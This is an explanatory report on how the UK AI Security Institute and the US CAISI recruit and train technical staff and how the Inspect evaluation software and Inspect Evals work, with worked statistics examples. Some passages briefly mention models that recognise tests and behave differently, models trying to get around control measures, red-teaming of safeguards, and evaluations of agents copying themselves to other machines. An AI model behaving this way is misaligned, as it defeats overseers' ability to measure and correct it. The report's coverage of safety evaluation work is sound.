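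The institute recruited technical staff from abroad. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, whereas its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some technical jobs are still closed to newcomers from abroad. In 2025 the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, advertised for a research lead to track the progress of frontier AI. The job required a security clearance, for which applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for at least two years. In 2026 it restricted two engineering posts on its chemical and biological team to British nationals.

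### Skills, tests and junior posts

In the summer of 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a research scientist to join one of five teams, which worked on chemical and biological risks, cyber misuse, safeguards, societal impacts and autonomous systems. It offered between £85,000 and £135,000 for 12 to 24 months. Candidates needed some of the following:

- a PhD or equivalent research experience, in machine learning or in a subject relevant to the team
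- strong Python, the programming language most AI researchers use, and at least basic machine learning
- experience with language models, such as writing prompts, building tools around them or fine-tuning them
- statistics, including power calculations, which show how large a study must be to detect an effect

The institute expected few people to be expert in both machine learning and a field such as biology, and encouraged specialists in either to apply. The job was to build evaluations, but the institute did not ask for experience of evaluating models. It prioritised "preparedness to acquire any missing knowledge", which makes sense because few people had done the work before. A training course in evaluations would therefore have given an applicant no formal advantage in 2024, though it might have helped in the tests.

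Applicants to the institute wrote up to 500 words on the most important technical projects for the government to undertake in the next few months. They could then face a coding test with a 72-hour limit, a technical take-home test and four interviews, one of which covered the take-home test. The current process is similar but can be shorter, with one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Tests like these favour practical ability over impressive CVs, so they suit graduates of an intensive course better than a process based on qualifications would.

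By 2025 the institute was listing "model evaluations knowledge" and "AI safety research knowledge" among the criteria for several jobs, and candidates could by then study both subjects. It also wanted people who knew how developers design and train frontier models, and who could write code efficiently, choose good research problems and learn through coaching. For its safeguards team, it welcomed people with experience of attacking any kind of system, including security researchers who had never worked on AI.

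Junior openings also became easier to find. The August 2024 advert started at level 4 and called for research experience, while the 2025 adverts covered level 3 and above. The AI Security Institute offered mentoring, training and junior posts on its societal impacts team. For a research lead, it said a PhD was "not necessary". In 2026 it advertised six-month research posts at level 3, suited to people who had just finished a master's degree or were early in a PhD.

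Junior roles still called for experience. The 2025 adverts for the post-training team, which works on getting the best performance out of models, described good candidates as people who had published machine learning research or worked as machine learning or software engineers. Someone who had taken one course and never built anything would have struggled to get one of these jobs. But a programmer who had recently retrained could now see a salary, a level and a list of skills to aim for, which the Taskforce had not offered in 2023.

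### From measuring risks to reducing them

When Irving started in April 2024, most of the institute's technical work consisted of evaluations. While deciding whether to join, he had asked what he would do if other people already had evaluations covered. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that by October he was spending most of his time on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evaluations can supply some of that evidence.

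The institute was also hiring for work beyond evaluations by then. At the same time as it advertised for the research scientist, the AI Safety Institute wanted a senior research scientist to work under Gal, on between £105,000 and £135,000. The successful candidate would choose among four lines of research:

- drawing out the full abilities of models, including by finding new ways around their safeguards
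- explaining how models reach their answers
- changing how models behave, in ways that last when users change their prompts
- alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend

Of the four lines of research, only the work on drawing out models' abilities directly supported evaluations. A model that fails a hacking test without tools may pass with them, so evaluators who don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities will underestimate the danger. The other three aimed to make models safer or easier to understand.

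The AI Security Institute made its change of emphasis explicit after it was renamed in February 2025. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it said that it had spent the past year building evaluations and would now scale up its research into reducing the risks. It was hiring research scientists and engineers for its safeguards, alignment and control teams. Control means designing protections that hold even if a model is trying to get around them. In an advert that closed in June 2025, the institute described alignment as a "new team" within its Solutions Group.

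The old and new work were closely related, as in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The institute sought researchers with interpretability experience for its Model Transparency team in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed on 7 June 2026. The team studies problems such as models that recognise a test and behave differently during it. If a model can do this, the institute can no longer trust its evaluations, so it wanted interpretability researchers partly to keep the evaluations useful.

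Surviving adverts show that by 2025 the institute had begun recruiting alignment, control and safeguards researchers while continuing to recruit evaluators. They don't show what share of vacancies each kind of work made up. The post-training team of 2025 existed largely to make evaluations more accurate, and in June 2026 the institute still wanted engineers who could design and run them. A training programme that moved from alignment research to evaluations to please the institute would have met only part of its demand.

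### Senior recruits and staff turnover

Irving's recruitment mattered to Hogarth because others had thought it impossible. In July 2023, when Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring, a possible recruit had doubted they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had led a safety team at OpenAI before joining Google DeepMind, and was best known for proposing debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too hard to check alone. He agreed to join the institute in December 2023 but did not officially start until April 2024, two months after Hogarth announced his arrival.

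Irving said he joined the institute because safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself and too few senior researchers were helping governments and companies to coordinate. He was also uneasy that safety work inside a company can speed up AI development as well as making it safer. He did not mention pay as a reason. He discussed the move with many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. Hogarth was counting on motives like Irving's when he decided to compete on mission, but Irving was already committed to AI safety.

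Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, and he still leads a laboratory at Oxford. Hogarth named four research directors between September 2023 and February 2024: Gal, Chowdhury, Irving and Summerfield. By November 2026 only Summerfield remained in the job.

In March 2025 the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page named six leaders: Hogarth, Ilott, Leung, Irving, Gal and Summerfield. Twenty months later Hogarth, Leung and Summerfield were still there, although Leung had moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair. In that time the role of director passed from Ilott to Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI official at GCHQ, and then to Henry de Zoete.

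Nobody whose reasons for leaving are public left for an AI company. Krueger returned to academia, Chowdhury returned to her other projects, and Irving left to move to California for family reasons and to found a non-profit that will work on alignment. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving called the institute his favourite job to date and said he would continue to advise it. An active San Francisco office might have made it easier to keep him, though he also wanted to start his own organisation. The institute also continued to attract people from AI companies. Pawan Mudigonda, one of its current research directors, came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms.

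Senior departures are a poor guide to turnover among less senior staff. Companies would most like to hire the institute's mid-level engineers, who know how the government tests models and would gain most from a higher salary, but nobody announces their departures. The institute's progress reports and annual reviews do not include a turnover rate. Some staff may well have gone to AI companies, but there is no public count.

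The institute planned for some turnover. The jobs it advertised in August 2024 lasted 12 to 24 months, and civil servants could take them only on loan from their departments. If everyone stayed for two years, a team of 100 would need 50 new people a year to stay the same size, which would give training programmes a steady source of vacancies even after the institute stopped growing. But demand can be irregular. In July 2026 the institute said it was "scaling quickly", but in November its *Careers* page listed no open technical research posts.

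## The US AI Safety Institute: a small budget and a change of government

The US AI Safety Institute started with no money of its own, whereas the British government gave its Taskforce £100 million before it had a chair. The institute's leaders arrived three months after the government announced it. On 7 February 2024, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, introduced Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Kelly was a White House aide and a driving force behind President Biden's executive order on AI, which set out much of the institute's work. Tabassi already worked at NIST.

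### Seven leaders and $10 million

NIST had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, but in February VentureBeat could not find out where the institute's funding would come from. Rumman Chowdhury, who had recently advised the UK institute, called it an "unfunded mandate". In March the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set the institute up. Robusto pointed out in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that NIST's budget fell by more than 10% in the same fiscal year. On a budget of $1.6 billion, that is a cut of at least $160 million, or 16 times the maximum announced for the institute.

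By April 2024 NIST wanted $65 million from Congress to carry out the main parts of the executive order, Axios reported. For fiscal 2025 it requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. More than 90 groups supported the request, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Senate's appropriations committee agreed to the full amount. But the institute received only $10 million in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026.

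On 16 April 2024 Raimondo added five people to the institute's leadership. The table is based on the biographies in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Name | Job at the institute | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI |
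| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California; earlier two government research agencies |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University, on leave |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House |

Four of the seven came from government and two from universities. Only Christiano had run a technical team at a company that made frontier models. His job was to design and run the institute's tests, focusing on model capabilities that could threaten national security. The UK institute already had 23 technical researchers by then.

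The number of technical staff who worked under Christiano is uncertain. In June 2024, Kelly described the team as "drawn from frontier labs, academia, and government" in slides that NIST published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). She listed offices in San Francisco and Washington but gave no headcount. The $10 million budget sets a rough upper limit. It would pay 51 people at $195,200 each, the top salary in NIST's adverts of late 2025, and leave nothing for benefits, offices or computing. Two or three dozen technical staff is a more plausible guess. The number could be higher if NIST paid some people from other budgets, or if universities and non-profits shared the cost of staff they lent.

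The institute also competed with the rest of the government for people with AI skills. Biden had begun a recruitment drive for federal AI specialists, and the White House said in October 2024 that the government had hired 250 through it. The task force in charge planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Lawfare.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it, citing at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". One source claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. The decision reportedly came directly from Raimondo, although the job was not a political appointment.

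According to VentureBeat's sources, Christiano's future colleagues objected to his links with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority. They reportedly feared that these links could compromise the institute's objectivity. In Britain, journalists at The Citizens had made a similar complaint about his seat on the UK Taskforce's advisory board.

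In December 2023, members of both parties on the House science committee had raised concerns unrelated to Christiano in a letter to NIST about a planned research partnership with RAND. They complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for its grants, and that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by subject experts. The quality of the research is a more serious worry for a measurement agency than anyone's philosophical views, because NIST's standing depends on methods that outsiders can check. In early 2024, the methods for testing frontier models were new and came from a small group of people who mostly knew one another.

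Some readers doubted VentureBeat's story when it came out. It did not say how many people had threatened to resign or whether its sources worked at NIST. A reporter would normally mention that sources worked there, because it strengthens the claim, but an employee who feared being identified might have asked her to leave it out. The article also named no one who had resigned. It is decent evidence that some people at NIST were unhappy, but poor evidence that the agency was about to lose many of its scientists.

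Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gave the fullest defence of Christiano in the article. He argued that the executive order gave NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". This is only partly convincing, because Christiano was not a weapons specialist and his degrees were in mathematics and computer science. His real qualification was that he had started the evaluation work that became METR. Kaushik also thought the quick hire deserved praise because the order's deadlines required it, and the first of NIST's remaining deadlines fell in June 2024.

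But Kaushik understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He also hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment was going to drive away some of the agency's best people.

Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called him "precisely the caliber of expert we need", and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the appointment as a sign that the department would handle AI risks in a neutral and balanced way. Axios published both comments with the department's announcement, which it had received exclusively, so they are endorsements rather than independent assessments. Neither comment addressed how NIST would check the new methods.

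### Federal hiring rules for one applicant

NIST's most detailed adverts for evaluators date from after the change of government, so they are an imperfect guide to what it wanted in 2024. They do show how federal hiring works. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), which was open from 3 to 23 February 2026, advertised a job designing and running evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, building the software for them and briefing officials on the results.

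CAISI staff had to be US citizens, so a foreign graduate of a training programme could apply to the UK institute but could not get a staff job at CAISI.

Applicants' résumés were limited to two pages, and NIST would not read anything beyond that. Applicants could also answer four written questions, which NIST would not score, and had to certify that they had not used a chatbot to write the answers.

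Staff would then compare her experience with a minimum standard. The lower of the two grades on offer required a year of work equivalent to grade 12 of the General Schedule, the 15-grade pay scale for most federal office jobs. That work had to include technical AI research or building software systems. The higher grade required a year at about grade 14, including leading technical teams. A degree could not replace the experience, but unpaid work counted. Applicants could also use "specific, intensive training" to show basic computing skills, so a training programme might have helped her, although a short course could not have supplied the whole year.

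Under ordinary federal rules, the agency would next score and rank the applicants and give preference to military veterans. NIST instead used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip those steps when there is a severe shortage of candidates. Everyone who met the minimum standard went to the hiring manager. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, has authorised direct hire for technical AI jobs until 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. The think tank thought that direct hire made selection easier but that attracting good candidates remained the harder problem.

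Pay is a large part of that problem. The advertised salary was between $121,785 and $197,200. In 2025 the top General Schedule salary was $195,200, and awards and bonuses could raise it to at most $250,600. The think tank put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000, so the applicant would probably have taken a pay cut of more than half. The top of the advertised range was almost the same as the UK institute's.

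She would have to disclose her finances within 30 days of starting and again every year. She might also have to sell most of her shares in technology companies, a heavy cost for anyone whose employer had paid them partly in stock.

NIST could then require her to serve a one-year trial period. Her employment would end after that year unless the agency certified in writing that keeping her advanced the public interest. The agency could consider her performance, its own needs and the efficiency of the federal service, so she could lose the job even if she did it well. If she stayed, NIST could extend the appointment up to four years without advertising the job again. After that she would have to find another post.

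Some specialist jobs had stricter requirements. In 2026 NIST advertised for a senior specialist in offensive cyber operations who already held a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. Applicants also needed experience of work such as finding vulnerabilities or writing programs to exploit them, and a degree in computer science or one with enough mathematics and computing. An AI company or a training programme could teach someone to evaluate models but could not grant the clearance, so the likely candidates were people who had worked for the military, an intelligence agency or a defence contractor.

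### What happened in 2025

In February 2024 Chowdhury had welcomed the decision to put the institute inside NIST. Its staff were federal employees rather than political appointees, she said, so the work was "not at the whims of whoever is in power". But new federal employees usually spend their first year on probation, when they are much easier to dismiss. The institute had done most of its hiring in 2024, so its staff had little protection when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

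Trump quickly rescinded Biden's executive order. The institute survived because the order was not its only legal basis, but it soon lost its leadership. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year, and Kelly announced her departure in early February.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to be fired imminently, and described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of firings at up to about 500. Some employees had already received verbal notice, but officials had not made a final decision on the total. The next day, Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation and that the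 cuts might end it.

On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed only 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number in the reports. Of these, 42 worked on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios (2025) reported that "no technical staff were included". If that covers all 73, the evaluators kept their jobs, although the institute may have lost some administrators. If it refers only to the CHIPS employees, the other 31 may have included evaluators.

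It is also unclear why the department stopped at 73 dismissals. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had no authority to order agencies to fire people. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) cited the ruling as a reason it was surprising that NIST dismissed anyone. The ruling may have discouraged a larger round. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing and may also have wanted to keep it.

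Even so, the threat probably did some damage. For two weeks the institute's staff had good reason to think they were about to lose their jobs, and people who can test frontier models can easily find other work. The total of 73 would not include anyone who left quietly. Candidates choosing between the institute and a company or non-profit that spring would also have learned that a year's probation in government was a real risk.

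Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI on 3 June but kept it inside NIST, with much the same testing work.

### Recruiting again, and stopping

CAISI's workload grew faster than its budget. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including security research, national security evaluations and analysis of foreign AI. In December 2025 it began recruiting for this work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, biologists and measurement specialists to fill in a short form. They could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or work with CAISI through a non-profit. Like the British form of 2023, the form was open to almost anyone, including people with a "passion for AI" who were unsure whether they would fit.

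On 19 December, the day it published the form, NIST also publicised a vacancy for a research scientist. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gave a salary of between $120,579 and $195,200. The scientist would design scientifically sound evaluations, study how AI systems performed in workplaces, and test evaluation methods, for example by checking whether a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or an automated scoring method was reliable. The vacancy had opened on 4 December and was due to close on 29 December, so anyone who learned of it from this notice had ten days, over Christmas, to write a two-page résumé.

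Some of the jobs advertised in 2026 were for people who could build evaluations, and others were for people who knew a particular threat. In addition to the Frontier Assessment and cyber posts, NIST advertised a job evaluating AI models that work with biological data, such as tools for designing proteins and other molecules. The UK institute advertised a similar mix in 2024, but the American experience requirements and security conditions left less room for beginners.

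Recruiting people to lead the centre was harder. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also run the centre until someone replaced Fall, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

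In the week of Fall's resignation, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said it was hard to get people to work in government, especially experts in testing, who could easily earn more elsewhere. Hogarth had given a similar explanation in 2023. Kratsios wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", the phrase that some of the UK institute's staff used about their own jobs.

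Short tours can work, but the American centre would need a steady supply of vacancies and enough permanent staff to teach new arrivals, which is difficult on a flat $10 million a year. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum as an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

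By the autumn the centre had stopped advertising jobs. *Careers at CAISSI*, which NIST updated on 30 September 2026 to use the centre's new name, lists six teams, each marked "not hiring at this time": Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. Applied Systems still takes part in a National Academies research associateship scheme, with application rounds in February and August. NIST calls the teams small but gives no headcount, so the number of technical staff remains as uncertain as it was in 2024.

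The centre may be about to lose some senior staff to the White House. In October a White House official told the news site The Information that three of them would move there and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research.

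Supporters of the new arrangement hope it will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI companies. That would also make recruitment harder, because evaluators who accept a government salary for the sake of independence would have less reason to do so if political appointees controlled what the public learns from the tests.

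## Inspect: the UK institute's evaluation software and its paid outside work

In 2024 the UK institute made Inspect, the evaluation software its staff used, free to download so that anyone could practise on it. It also paid outsiders for single pieces of work and published the standard the work had to meet. In these ways it could influence what people learned without hiring them, at a time when it was adding perhaps 30 technical staff a year.

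The institute built Inspect to run its own tests, then released it on 10 May 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone may use and change the code for free. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes it as the first such platform released by a state-backed body. Hogarth hoped that other people would use it for their own safety tests and add to it. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, he gave the need for coordination across borders and institutions as his reason for choosing open source. He did not mention training newcomers, so any effect on what they learned was probably a by-product.

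### How Inspect works

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with a question in one column and the right answer, or guidance for marking, in another. The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply, but evaluators can chain several solvers, for example to make the model reason step by step, answer, and criticise its own answer. The scorer compares the final answer with the right answer or marking guidance.

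A program can easily check whether a model chose option B, but if it only compared the text, it would mark "3 + 2x" wrong when the target was "2x + 3". The UK institute's *Inspect* documentation describes a scorer that asks a model whether two such expressions are equivalent, and another that uses a model to mark factual answers. By default, the model being tested marks its own answers, but the evaluator can choose a different model.

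To test an agent, the evaluator uses a solver in which the model reasons about the task, uses a tool, looks at the result and repeats until it submits an answer. Inspect comes with tools for running commands, writing Python and searching the web. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its code away from the evaluator's computer, and the evaluator can limit its messages, time and spending. In one example from the documentation, the agent explores a practice machine to find a hidden string of text, and the scorer only checks whether the submitted answer contains that string.

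Inspect also keeps a log of every run, but evaluators still have to build the scenario themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a model knows about birds. This example uses invented numbers.

1. She writes 100 multiple-choice questions in a spreadsheet. One row asks which of four birds cannot fly: (A) swallow, (B) emu, (C) robin or (D) pigeon. The target is B.
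2. Inspect reads the file as a dataset. She sets it to shuffle the options, so that a model with a habit of choosing A gains nothing from it.
3. The solver puts each question to the model with its lettered options and asks for a letter.
4. The scorer gives 1 for a match with the target and 0 for anything else. The model gets 80 right, so its accuracy is 80%.

The documentation does the same job for a published set of questions in fewer than 30 lines of Python.

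The 80% is an estimate, because another 100 questions about birds would have given a slightly different score. Inspect can report the standard error, which measures this uncertainty. For a proportion p from n questions, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With a score of 80% on 100 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 72% to 88%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

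Suppose a second model gets 86 right. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes two ways to judge whether it is better. The simpler one treats the scores as independent and combines their standard errors, which gives √(0.04² + 0.035²) = 0.053. The 95% interval for the 6-point difference then runs from about −4 to 16 points, so the second model might be no better.

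Both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose the second model got 7 questions right that the first got wrong, and the first got 1 right that the second got wrong. On the other 92 questions the difference is zero. The standard deviation of the differences is about 0.28. Dividing it by √100 gives a standard error of 0.028, so the interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, and the second model is probably better. The paired method is more precise because it removes the variation in difficulty between questions.

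Models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so evaluators may repeat the whole set. Abbas and colleagues decide how many runs to do with a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. They stop adding runs once the average variance of the model's answers to a single question, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the variance between questions.

The first model's total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If 0.04 of that came from inconsistent answers and 0.12 from differences between questions, four runs would cut the 0.04 to 0.01 and the standard error from 4 points to 3.6. More runs could not bring it below about 3.5, but writing 300 more questions would bring it down to 2.

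### Inspect Evals

On 13 November 2024 the institute released Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations written for Inspect, which newcomers could copy and learn from. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been building the same tests separately, duplicating work and leaving it without outside review. The institute's partners on the collection were Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit that began by supporting effective altruism groups at universities, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. More than a dozen users had already contributed evaluations.

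Inspect Evals formally launched in November, but its *About the Register* dates the project to May 2024, when it was a handful of examples to accompany Inspect. It had more than 70 evaluations by the summer of 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. The documentation's figure of over 200 in November 2026 may count individual tasks, since one evaluation can contain several.

UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* catalogue ranges from primary-school maths problems to 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It includes 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself to other machines. It also covers aviation regulations, Ugandan culture and a Thai school examination. One section covers bias, which the institute dropped from its remit in 2025, so the collection evidently reflects the contributors'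 interests as well as the institute's.

Arcadia Impact manages Inspect Evals under contract to the institute. According to its funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*, it delivered work worth about £110,000 between January and September 2025. The next contract, worth £53,000 over three months, paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, although Arcadia had asked for three. Arcadia raised another $50,000 through Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000 of this and thought a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or even millions.

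### The volunteer engineers

Outside contributors could choose a task from a public list, write the code and send it to Arcadia's maintainers, who reviewed it and asked for corrections. Anthony Duong, who made six contributions, said the reviews "helped me learn". This is a testimonial from Arcadia's funding proposal, but detailed criticism from experienced engineers is useful training for someone who works alone.

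Arcadia also ran a more structured programme through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce. It put volunteers into groups of five to ten for five weeks, under one technical project manager. They spent the first week learning how the project worked. Each volunteer then wrote a plan covering what the evaluation would test, how it would score answers and how to check that it worked. After the manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, the volunteer wrote the code, and pairs tested each other's work.

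The volunteers turned evaluations from published papers into Inspect code. They learned to build a reliable test and to check logs for signs that a model had failed because of a broken tool, but they did not decide what was worth measuring. A specialist in biological weapons or fraud would have needed other training to design an evaluation from scratch.

The programme's quality check shows why statistics matters in this work. Volunteers ran a leading model on their version and compared the score with the published one, and Arcadia required them to investigate any gap larger than 5%. To save money, they often used a random subset of the questions, at a cost of no more than $100. If the 5% means percentage points, a correct version with the 4-point standard error in the bird example would fail this check about one time in five, and a volunteer could spend days looking for a mistake that did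 not exist.

Arcadia's co-director Joe Hardie told the blogger Gaspar in an interview that the taskforce was a way into AI safety for experienced software engineers who had never worked in the field. Its first project was contributing to Inspect, the institute's open software. Arcadia recruited the first group of volunteers mostly by inviting engineers it already knew.

Neither Hardie nor Arcadia's funding proposal gave the number of volunteers who later found jobs as evaluators, but the proposal does include individual cases. Matt Fisher, an engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, volunteered in July 2024 and became a paid contractor on Inspect Evals the following January. Jay Bailey, a MATS alumnus, came instead from the institute, where he worked as a research engineer for about a year and a half before Arcadia hired him as the project's technical lead. Arcadia also runs LASR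 Labs, which reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs is a full-time, 13-week research course with its own selection process, so its success rate is weak evidence about the taskforce's.

According to Abbas and colleagues, the institute paid for the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, while Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the coordination of the volunteer groups. The volunteers learned on the institute's software, and Open Philanthropy's money covered much of the teaching. Without that money, Inspect Evals might still have existed, but with fewer organised opportunities for newcomers.

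Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluation code on 8 May 2026. Contributors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds it to a public register. The maintainers found that they could not check so many evaluations thoroughly or stop updates to one from breaking another. The register makes it easier to publish an evaluation, but newcomers' code now gets mostly automated checks instead of a maintainer's review.

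### The bounty, the grants and the call for collaborators

In November 2024 UK AISI gave people a financial reason to learn its free evaluation software by launching a bounty for evaluations of autonomous agents and for agent scaffolding. Applicants first submitted a design. The institute gave those who reached the second stage of the evaluation strand £2,000 for computing, and expected to pay between £3,000 and £15,000 for a successful evaluation task. It based these sums on £100 to £200 per hour of development.

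The bounty's hourly rate was generous compared with the institute's salaries. On a 37-hour week, the institute's £85,000 starting salary for a level 4 post comes to about £44 an hour, and even its £145,000 ceiling comes to about £75. But an applicant could work for weeks and receive only the money for computing, and the bounty offered no pension or colleagues to ask for help. It suited people who already had a job, and perhaps those who wanted to find out whether they liked the work.

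The institute also gave applicants much of what a course would have, publishing its standard for evaluations of autonomous systems, a code template, a reading list and recordings of two question sessions. Scaffolds had to be Inspect solvers, so anyone submitting one had to learn the software. Arcadia Impact supported the bounty with a research sprint in London, which offered £3,400 in prizes and workshops by Hobbhahn and by Michael Schmatz of the institute (Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*).

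*Getting started with model evaluations* (Emergent Behaviour, 2024) describes how the bounty led a newcomer to a first evaluation. The blogger was taking an AI safety course run by BlueDot, a training organisation, and had reached a week on model evaluations. The reading was a Google DeepMind paper that argued for testing models before and after release. The bounty then gave the blogger a topic, since the institute particularly wanted tests of autonomous agents. This is one person's account, but it shows how a government's offer of money could change what a student practised even though the syllabus stayed the same.

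The institute extended the first deadline by two weeks because of "higher-than-expected interest". It does not appear to have published the number of applicants or winners, or how much it paid out, so the extension is the only public sign of demand. Nobody outside the institute can tell whether the bounty produced evaluations that the institute used.

The institute also paid for outside research through its Systemic AI Safety grants, which went to UK-based organisations and their international partners. The grants covered the risks of AI across society, and evaluations were only a small part of that subject. The UK AI Security Institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025, who could have received at most £4 million in total. In their anniversary post, Ilott and Leung also invited outside researchers to collaborate with the institute on safeguards, safety cases and the science of evaluations.

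| Scheme | Work | Money | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, from November 2024 | Agent evaluations and scaffolding | £2,000 for computing, then £3,000–£15,000 per successful task | No published count of winners |
| Systemic AI Safety grants, 2024–25 | Risks of AI across society | Up to £200,000 each | 20 recipients |
| Call for collaborators, 2024 | Safeguards, safety cases, science of evaluations | No published sum | No published count |
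| Inspect Evals contracts, 2025 | Maintaining the collection | About £110,000 to September, then £53,000 | Over 90 evaluations by September 2025 |

The contracts for Inspect Evals totalled about £163,000 over 11 months, roughly 0.25% of the institute's £66 million annual budget. They probably brought more newcomers into evaluation work than the much larger grants did, because they paid for work that newcomers could contribute to. But some of the institute's outside work led people away from evaluations. Arcadia's eight-person alignment team, which works closely with the institute's own alignment team, grew out of an application to the institute (Draganov and Robertson, in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*).

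### Inspect as a common skill

Inspect spread quickly among organisations that test models for safety. Apollo Research had spent a year developing its own software and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new evaluations in Inspect (Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024)). This is strong evidence of Inspect's spread, because replacing working software takes real work.

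In its 2025 funding proposal, Arcadia listed the UK institute, CAISI, METR and RAND among the users of Inspect Evals. Arcadia had reason to choose impressive names because it was asking for money, but it had also received detailed feedback from six staff at the UK institute and two at CAISI, who wanted improvements to the evaluations. Such requests are better evidence of regular use than praise would be. Arcadia admitted that some evaluations crashed and others failed without anyone noticing. Schmatz added that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals.

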